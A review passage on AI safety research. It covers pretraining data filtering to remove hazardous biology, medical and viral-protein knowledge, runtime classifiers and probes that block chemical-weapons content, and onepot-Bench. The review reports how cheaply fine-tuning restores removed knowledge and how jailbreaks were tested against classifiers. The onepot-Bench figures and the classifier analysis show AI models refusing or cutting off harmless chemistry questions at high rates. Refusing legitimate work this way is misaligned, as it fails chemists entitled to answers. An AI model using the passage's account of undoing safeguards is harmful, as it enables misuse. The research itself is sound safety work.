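*Deep Ignorance* used the largest models of the studies in this section that pretrained on filtered data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues released it in August 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. The team wanted to keep the models from learning the kind of biology knowledge covered by WMDP, the benchmark that also contains WMDP-Chem.

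The filter worked in four steps:

1. A large language model read 15,231 research papers close to the hazard and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. It then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. The team kept only terms that were concentrated in those papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178.
2. A program searched every document in the corpus for these terms. Any document with fewer than two stayed in, which settled the matter for 91.58% of pretraining documents.
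3. Documents with two or more terms went to ModernBERT, a small text classifier. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that it would recognise the subject in other forms.
4. ModernBERT gave each document a probability of being hazardous. The filter removed documents above a threshold and returned the rest to the corpus.

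Filtering in this order saves computing, because looking up words takes very little and the classifier reads fewer than one document in ten. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

On a test that included web pages, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which an immunology student would routinely encounter.

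The classifier's threshold also made a large difference. The team usually set it at 0.0105, so the filter removed documents to which the classifier assigned more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. With a threshold of 0.5, which limits removal to documents rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of the 8.42% that the blocklist alone removed.

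### What the filtered models had not learned

Deep Ignorance trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion, used in a final training stage, included more specialised material. Models trained on filtered data and those trained on unfiltered data were given the same number of tokens.

| Filter in the main stage, then the final stage | Documents removed | Biology hazard test, with options | Biology hazard test, without options | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
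|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist, then blocklist | 8.42%, then 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then blocklist and ModernBERT | 8.42%, then 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The two hazard tests are stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions. The team found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original set, almost twice the score expected from guessing. The first version therefore drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second never shows the model the options together, and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The chemistry questions come from the same project and may have a similar flaw, in which case some WMDP-Chem scores overstate models' chemical knowledge.

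When the questions were given without answer options, filtering reduced the models' accuracy to roughly 25%, the score expected from guessing. When options were included, filtering removed 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing in the blocklist version and half of that margin in the other version. Both reductions are larger than the 33% in Anthropic's experiment, although the questions and models were different.

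General ability hardly changed, and the average rose in the version that used ModernBERT in the final stage. That version filled the gaps with documents that the blocklist had flagged and ModernBERT had cleared, so its training data still included plenty of science. But the team measured harmless biology with school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the target. A working virologist therefore can't tell from these results how much less useful the filter would make a model for them. The team also deliberately kept the models weak, stopping training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original biology questions.

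### Ten thousand steps of further training

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on related scientific text. For comparison, it applied a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking to unfiltered models, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

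The team also trained the models further on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models learned nothing about the target. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Deep Ignorance is more cautious, noting that 10,000 training steps is not a lot in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands. The researchers put more hope in the difficulty of collecting good training text. Even WMDP's relatively harmless papers and questions were expensive to assemble, and truly hazardous material should be harder to collect. They acknowledge that nobody knows how closely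 the effort spent collecting such text relates to its effect.

Filtering offered no protection when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when they could read the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods together gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied text. The authors point out that a person who can look up a document gains little from having a model read it to them. That seems right for a single fact but is less convincing for a long technical procedure, which an untrained reader may need explained.

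The team also tried to go beyond filtering by adding deliberately false biology text to the final training stage, expecting that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. The attempt failed, and the false text often raised scores on the hazard tests, perhaps because it familiarised the models with the vocabulary and helped them guess.

### Removing words instead of documents

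A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only a few of its paragraphs are sensitive. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, filters individual tokens to avoid this. The experiments aimed to remove medical knowledge from the models while keeping their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens to cover phrases as well as keywords. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

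The researchers used the labels in two ways. In masking, the medical tokens remain in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the original token never reaches the model. A travel article that mentions malaria tablets would lose only the words about the tablets.

With token removal, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little the model learned in pretraining, and doesn't mean an attacker would need 7,000 times as much effort. When Rathi and Radford trained the models further on medical text, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU.

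The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences. In other tests, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same loss in medical performance.

Token removal also made refusals easier to teach. After training to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused twice as many of them as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model only has to recognise material it never trained on. If so, it would have trouble refusing some medical topics while answering others, and they did find that filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

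The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text, and the model has to be larger to compensate.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains models against some of the text that a filter would normally discard. The models had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again with medicine as the target and biology as its neighbour. A classifier ranked documents by medical content, and the filter removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. The most medical quarter of the removed text served as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a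 batch of these examples.

The researchers measured how durable the filtering was by counting how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | Tokens needed, smallest model | Tokens needed, largest model | Harm to biology, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | +0.44 |
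| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | +0.59 |

The last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting correct answers to biology questions, compared with an unfiltered model. Suppression made the largest model 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and it harmed biology performance less than token filtering or RMU. The harm to performance in other subjects was small under every method, at most 0.16 on the same scale.

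The 20-fold advantage is relative to a very small amount of further training. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi themselves call these amounts small. Every method failed within the amount of further training they tested. The trend may matter more than the absolute amounts, because the advantage over plain filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. They haven't tested whether this continues beyond a billion parameters or holds for hazardous knowledge.

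### Marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, object to keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model, arguing that the model needs this knowledge to recognise which questions to refuse. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on biology papers in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. In a second stage, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them otherwise. Users of the deployed model never get the marker, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

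They tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, mainly on biology. The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were:

| Method | WMDP biology | Average of biology, virology and non-science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

The method scores below guessing on the hazardous questions because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. In a test where the models wrote their own answers, the inoculated model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. The model given only refusal training refused 48.2% of the ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues also varied how many correct hazardous answers the model learned, and found that models that had learned more refused more selectively.

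This evidence is useful to companies that serve models from their own computers. It doesn't help open-weight developers, who need the hazardous knowledge removed, because the method deliberately keeps that knowledge in the weights and the paper explicitly excludes anyone who has them. EleutherAI's own account of *Deep Ignorance* makes the general point that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. Lee and colleagues compared their method with unlearning and refusal training but not with a filtered model, so their results don't show whether their method or filtering hinders legitimate virologists more.

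### Protein models and an 80-dollar repair

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that read biological sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to predict missing letters. The developers of one such model, ESM3, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its open version. The developers of Evo 2, which reads DNA, removed the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

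In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) examined whether Evo 2's filtering is robust when people can fine-tune the model. Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers. Neither group could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered copy, because none exists.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, made that comparison possible in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some copies on the full protein collection and others with some or all viral proteins removed. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed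 only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

The filters were selective in a test where models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, predictions improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter worsened viral predictions almost two thirds as much as the widest filter did, though the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries.

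However, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the loss on one measure, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families. Each model was trained only once, so some differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can selectively suppress an ability but is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

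### Why the verdicts on durability differ

*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions, which seem to contradict each other. *Deep Ignorance* calls filtering tamper-resistant, while the protein study says it isn't durable.

| Study | Test domain | Largest filtered model | What counted as recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | biology | 6.9 billion parameters | correct answers to questions | resisted up to about 300 million tokens |
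| DETER, filtering alone | medicine | 1.03 billion | predicting medical papers | recovered after 0.1 million tokens |
| DETER, with suppression | medicine | 1.03 billion | predicting medical papers | recovered after 2.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | viral proteins | 3 billion | predicting viral sequences and mutations | recovered within 1.4 billion tokens |

A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts the further training in *Deep Ignorance* at about 13 billion billion operations. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 billion billion to recover fully, so it withstood at least as much computing. *Deep Ignorance* compared its result with post-training safeguards, which failed much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues converted their own result into dollars and did the same for *Deep Ignorance*, estimating that reversing its safeguard would cost less than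 $100 if a suitable dataset already existed.

Protein sequences are stored in public databases and sorted by organism, so anyone who wants the removed data can find it. But text about weapons is scattered, uneven in quality and hard for a beginner to judge. The price given in the protein study excludes the work of finding and preparing data. The study describes this omission as reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other material.

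The results also depend on how each study measured recovery. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning many facts. This may be why filtering failed after only 100,000 tokens in DETER but still worked after 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which asked factual questions. The medical filter also left more relevant text in the training data, because health comes up on many kinds of web pages.

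The domains also differ in how much the removed subject has in common with the remaining data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* learned nothing about the removed subject from Wikipedia text. In the protein study, further training on non-viral proteins closed about 60% of the largest filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations. The same training improved the unfiltered model by less, and the filtered model still performed worse. The result suggests that viral and other proteins follow common rules, and that a model can learn part of a removed subject from the data that remains.

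Filtering reduced the target capability more in larger models in both the medical and the protein experiments, mainly because unfiltered models improved so much with size. Relearning took more compute in larger protein models, but in DETER the number of tokens needed to undo plain document filtering barely changed with model size. None of the filtered models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, which would make filtering less effective as models grow.

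### What carries over to chemistry

None of these studies tested hazardous chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* included ordinary chemistry text among the harmless examples used to train its classifier. Chen and colleagues did include chemical weapons in their experiment, but reported no separate result for them and did not measure durability. Any conclusion about chemistry therefore depends on how closely it resembles biology, medicine or proteins.

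Earlier researchers had found that removing toxic text from a corpus did not reliably produce a safer model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness, that a model can pick up anywhere. Some dangerous chemistry is of the first kind. The details of how to make a particular warfare agent appear in few documents, so a model trained without those documents would have to get the details from another source.

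Skill in synthesis is closer to the second description, because a model can learn it from thousands of harmless examples. A filter broad enough to remove this skill would ruin the model for chemists. The 2021 molecule generator proposed nerve agents that were missing from its training data, and a filtered language model with a strong grasp of chemistry might similarly infer some of the information missing from its own. However, planning a workable synthesis is much harder than proposing a structure.

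This makes the protein result a better guide to chemistry than the *Deep Ignorance* result in one respect. Chemical reactions, like proteins, follow common rules, so training on permitted material could restore part of what the filter removed. But chemistry is more like the biology text in that details of hazardous procedures are not collected in an organized public database, so anyone retraining a model would have to judge which sources were correct. A beginner would find that difficult, and an expert who could do it would have less need of the model.

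Filtering out hazardous synthesis would probably cause more collateral damage than any of these experiments did. In DETER, every method hurt biology, the subject closest to medicine, much more than more distant subjects. Hazardous synthesis is closely related to organic chemistry and drug manufacture, which are much of the reason a chemist would use the model.

Token-level filtering looks like the best fit for mixed documents. In a patent that uses phosgene to make a plastic, a good token filter could remove one sensitive passage and keep the polymer chemistry. But medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas a hazardous procedure consists mostly of ordinary laboratory words such as "heat", "stir" and "filter". Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, so it might still identify such a passage from its context. This would be harder in chemistry than it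 was in medicine, and labelling errors quickly weakened the filter in their experiments.

Filtering could also make it harder to train a model to refuse selectively. If filtered models cannot easily distinguish topics within the removed area, a developer may struggle to train one to tell a nurse the symptoms of exposure to a substance but refuse to explain how to make it. The corpus would have to keep enough safety information for the model to recognize it.

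Researchers could measure the overlap safely with a harmless family of compounds, such as azo dyes, which colour textiles and some foods. They could train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any documents about making these dyes. If the filtered model could still plan a sensible dye synthesis from general chemistry, then a model trained without documents about one class of weapon could probably work out some of the missing information in the same way. If it could not, the researchers could measure how much further training it needed to match the other model, and test both models on the reactions that dye chemistry shares with medicines and pesticides.

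## Classifiers that block chemical weapons content while a model is in use

A developer who filters training data can't change the result until the next training run. A runtime classifier is much easier to change, which was one reason Jerry Wei, a lead author of both of Anthropic's main papers on such classifiers, preferred it to data filtering. The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), also describes data filtering as less flexible, and uses chemical weapons as its detailed example.

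### A list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones

The system has one classifier for what users send and another for what the model writes. Both learn from a constitution, a set of written rules of the kind Anthropic also used to filter data. Under the chemical weapons constitution, a conversation is harmful if it concerns obtaining, making or preparing to use a chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or evading controls on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2.

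This definition combines a list of substances with the kind of information in the conversation. It therefore avoids the worst problem of a plain blocklist, which would also block questions about the history of a nerve agent or how doctors treat its victims. But the definition also has the schedules' gaps. It leaves out phosgene, which is in Schedule 3, chlorine, which is in no schedule, and many common poisons. The input classifier's prompt is somewhat broader and refers to chemical weapons in general.

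The constitution's harmless list is much longer. It has about 40 chemistry topics, including medicines, cleaning products, cooking, water treatment, batteries and laboratory safety, and it explicitly permits very basic information about chemical weapons. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging money, because these classifiers are only meant to catch chemical weapons. Other entries are innocent topics, some of which share words with the harmful list, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up farm production.

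Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers were more than 40% more robust to attack when their training included examples from the harmless list than when it did not. Harmless examples help to catch harmful requests because they let developers set a lower threshold for blocking. Suppose a poorly trained classifier gives a question about drain cleaner a score of 0.8. To avoid blocking that question, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.8, and a harmful request that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the drain-cleaner score to 0.2, the developer can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the harmful request.

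Most of the chemistry entries cover school-level chemistry or household products. None covers toxicology or pesticide research, which may partly explain why the classifiers later did badly on advanced questions. Sharma and colleagues report that they could reduce false positives by adding topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked, so a developer could add these research topics to the list.

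### From the lists to a working check

The constitution itself never runs. Anthropic uses it to produce training examples, as follows:

1. A helpful-only model writes requests on the topics in both lists and then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software translates and rewords the examples, and turns some into jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
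3. The team adds a pool of ordinary requests and answers, collected from contractors.
4. The team fine-tunes two copies of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the result. One becomes the input classifier and the other the output classifier.

The input classifier reads the whole request. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the answer stops there.

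Training takes into account that stopping a response is irreversible. Suppose the classifier's estimates after each of four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the user never sees the fourth token, so the drop to 0.3 makes no difference. Training therefore starts by using each estimate separately and gradually switches to using the highest estimate so far, which here gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. This teaches the classifier to wait for good evidence before giving a high score.

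Waiting to cut off an answer also carries a risk, because the user has already read everything before the cutoff. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%. In 1.17% of the attempts, the text the user would have seen before the cutoff already contained harmful information.

### The results in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical weapons classifiers on 5,681 jailbreaks, all aimed at the same ten questions and of kinds they had kept out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the jailbreaks by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers.

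On 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The average request had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so around 97% of the added compute came from processing the input a second time.

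Chemistry questions fared worse than the average conversation:

| Harmless questions | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations on all subjects | 0.38% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from real chatbot users | 3.4% more than without them |
| MMLU chemistry | 1.5% |
| GPQA chemistry | 26.05% |

The chemistry questions from real users came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them before the classifiers blocked any. The classifiers blocked more than a quarter of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues think the small classifiers did not understand the chemistry well enough. As evidence, they found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same robustness.

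The paper's best-known result comes from a different system, a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Anthropic later wrote that one had been found in a bug-bounty programme, though it may have been referring to a later round. The 95% for the chemical weapons classifiers comes from automated tests, and a determined person might do better than the software did.

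### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers all CBRN weapons and takes far less compute to run. The older output classifier read answers without the questions that prompted them. The new classifier reads both together, which made it more robust but required 50% more compute than the older system.

The team recovered the cost by putting a cheap check first and sending only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier. In the final version, the cheap check is a probe. A probe takes the model's activations at each token, which the model has to compute anyway, and turns them into a score:

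`probability of harm = σ(w·h + b)`

h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

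The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those conversations, the final score is 55% the probe's score and 45% the second classifier's. Combining them works better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

| System | Added compute (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
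|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output checks | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in compute is the clearest improvement. If the older design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%. This is a rough conversion, because the models and classifiers have changed since 2025.

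The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of their own version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but this overstates the improvement because the two figures come from systems with different constitutions and different samples of traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones did.

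Robustness probably improved too, but the evidence for the last step is weak. At the older system's rate, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found only one, which could be luck. No attack got the final system to answer all eight test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

The 0.05% comes from a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figure for chemistry, but they mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists may have benefited less than other users.

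### Who gets blocked in a million requests

Even if classifiers raise the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, nearly all of the additional blocked requests are legitimate, because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose that 20 in a million requests are real attempts to get help with a chemical weapon. The increase would block 3,800 more requests per million. If the classifiers catch 95% of the harmful ones, 19 of these blocks are correct and the other 3,781, or 99.5%, affect legitimate users.

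Nobody has published the real number of harmful requests, so the table includes a second assumed number, ten times as high. It also applies the 2026 refusal rate and, for simplicity, keeps the detection rate at 95%.

| Blocked requests per million | Harmful requests per million (assumed) | Correct blocks | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 20 | 19 | 3,781 | 99.5% |
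| 3,800 | 200 | 190 | 3,610 | 95.0% |
| 500 | 20 | 19 | 481 | 96.2% |
| 500 | 200 | 190 | 310 | 62.0% |

The classifiers can still be worth using despite these errors, because most wrongly blocked users lose only a few minutes, whereas one detailed answer to the wrong person could contribute to many deaths. But a company that banned users or called the police after a single block would usually be acting against someone innocent, so it needs other evidence first, such as a pattern of requests over time.

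The average also doesn't show how unevenly these blocks are spread among users. At the 3.4% rate measured for chemistry questions in 2025, someone who asked 30 such questions a day would get about one extra block a day, while someone who asked only about recipes and holidays might never get one. Such interruptions are a large part of what Wang and colleagues set out to measure with onepot-Bench.

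### Probes that react to single words

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that one or two sensitive terms could be enough to make a probe raise a false alarm, which is a problem for any subject with alarming vocabulary. In one of their examples, a probe of the kind Cunningham and colleagues designed flagged a novelist who wanted a name for a fictional disease.

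They trace the problem to how the probe learns. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must give a score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a window of 16 tokens and give the highest-scoring windows the most weight in training. The probe can therefore do well in training by reacting strongly to a few telltale words. Adding more harmless examples from the same field had not solved this.

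He and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, a conversation's score is now the plain average of its eight highest window scores. To see why this helps, suppose only three windows count. A harmless conversation about plastic foam that mentions phosgene once has top scores of 6, 0 and 0, while a harmful conversation has 3, 3 and 3. The harmless conversation would look worse if only the highest score counted, but averaging gives it a 2 and the harmful one a 3.

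Second, they added a penalty for uneven scores to discourage sudden jumps on single words. The penalty applies only to harmless conversations. A harmful conversation may contain a request in one place and further details much later, with ordinary text between them, and smoothing the scores tended to make the probe worse at detecting it.

The windows overlap, so all eight can come from one stretch of 23 tokens. The new rule therefore requires sustained evidence, perhaps a sentence long, but not evidence from distant parts of the conversation. The rule applies only during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average that weights each new score at 10% and the previous average at 90%.

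In the paper's headline result, the new training raised the detection rate by 35.55% compared with strong earlier probes, at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. This appears to be a biology result, because the paper pairs it with a 16.80% gain on another measure. That gain exactly matches the percentage-point difference between the new and old probes on the biology tests with Llama 3.1.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI, describes an open-weight input classifier based on Anthropic's method, with a constitution of 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the company generated harmless requests that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. In the company's own tests on general safety benchmarks, the classifier's two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% and 3.5% of harmless prompts.

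### The chemistry test

He and colleagues ran a separate experiment on chemical weapons, using the rules from the 2025 chemical weapons constitution. They had a language model write a harmful and a harmless request for each combination of rule, type of person and situation. They trained the probes on these requests, then tested whether the probes could distinguish 895 harmful requests, taken from Anthropic's earlier tests, from several collections of harmless text.

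The measure is a score out of 100 that averages the detection rate over false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10%, with the range from 0.1 to 1% counting as much as the range from 1 to 10%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Harmless collection | Contents | Examples | Earlier probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | school and college science questions | 626 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChemPile | chemistry from several branches | 685 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
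| WildChat, other subjects | real users' messages | 974 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 546 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| Ether0 | tasks for a chemistry reasoning model | 325 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| WildChat, chemistry | real users' chemistry questions | 895 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| SMolInstruct | designing a molecule from a description | 50 | 56.1 | 62.3 |

The average rose 2.8 points, from 78.9 to 81.7. It also rose 2.8 points with Qwen3 8B and 1.7 points with Gemma 2 9B. The paper's text reports larger chemistry gains for two of the three models, up to 7.9 points, but the results for the individual collections average to the smaller figures. The same method gained 14 to 20 points on the biology tests.

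The choice of harmless text may explain much of the gap. One of the biology tests used harmful and harmless conversations about biology, so both kinds contained similar language. The chemistry collections contain mostly ordinary chemistry, in which weapons vocabulary is presumably rare, so the new method had fewer false alarms from such vocabulary to remove. He and colleagues also built a test of 448 harmless prompts that each contained an alarming biological term, and every probe did worse on it than on the main biology tests. They did not build a chemical equivalent, which could have included safety data sheets, questions about the use of phosgene in making plastics, and the history of chemical warfare.

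For chemistry, which activations the probe read mattered more than how it was trained. Each layer of a language model has a part that moves information between tokens and a part that processes each token further. Probes that read the second part's output scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes that read the more common choice, the running total that layers pass along. Scores also rose with model size, from 76.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 80.5 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

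Developers should be cautious about using exam questions to test for false positives. Almost any probe does well on MMLU's exam questions. The new probe scored 99.9 there, but only 68.0 on chemistry questions from real users and 62.3 on designing molecules. The last figure is based on only 50 examples, though a working chemist might well use a model for that task.

Even the 1% false-positive rate in the headline result is 20 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refused. The lowest false-positive rate reported for chemistry is 0.1%, so the scores don't show how well the probe would work at 0.05%. He and colleagues add that performance still gets worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where discussing legitimate work can produce the same sustained signal as planning an attack.

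## onepot-Bench: how often models refuse ordinary chemistry

Anthropic measured the false positives of its own classifiers, mostly on general conversations. Wang and colleagues work at Onepot AI, a company that automates the synthesis of small molecules and uses language models to plan some of the work. In August 2026 they published onepot-Bench 0, which includes a test of how often models refuse chemists' harmless questions.

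### What the models had to answer

In the refusal test, 11 models were asked how to make each of 282 molecules: 50 benign molecules, 50 warfare agents, 50 poisons, 50 controlled drugs, 50 substances banned in sport and 32 explosives. Each molecule appeared in four notations, so about 200 requests were for benign molecules. Ten of the models were tested three times, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it replies.

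Some responses are neither a refusal nor an answer. A model may stop partway through an explanation, or the provider's safety system may cut it off. The model may also fail to identify the molecule in the request, or may describe the wrong one. Wang and colleagues calculate the refusal rate from only outright refusals and complete answers, and they report interrupted answers separately.

The other relevant test has 800 questions, 100 on each of eight molecular properties. For ethanol (`CCO`), a model might have to give the molecular weight (about 46) or the number of rings (none). A fifth of the molecules are biologics, large medicines of biological origin such as insulin. Most of the correct answers come from RDKit, the free chemistry toolkit, so a model that refuses one of these questions is usually withholding something anyone can calculate on a laptop.

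### Refusals of harmless requests

The table gives results for benign molecules, with the three effort levels in order. The last column is an estimate that combines the other two.

| Model | Refused outright | Interrupted partway | No complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 92, 96, 96% | 8, 11, 14% | 93, 96, 97% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26, 35, 39% | 32, 13, 5% | 50, 43, 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3, 4, 7% | 21, 9, 11% | 23, 13, 17% |
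| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8, 5, 6% | 4, 2, 0% | 12, 7, 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1, 3, 0% | 1, 0, 0% | 2, 3, 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0, 0, 0% | 4, 0, 0% | 4, 0, 0% |
| GPT-Rosalind | 0, 0, 2% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 2% |
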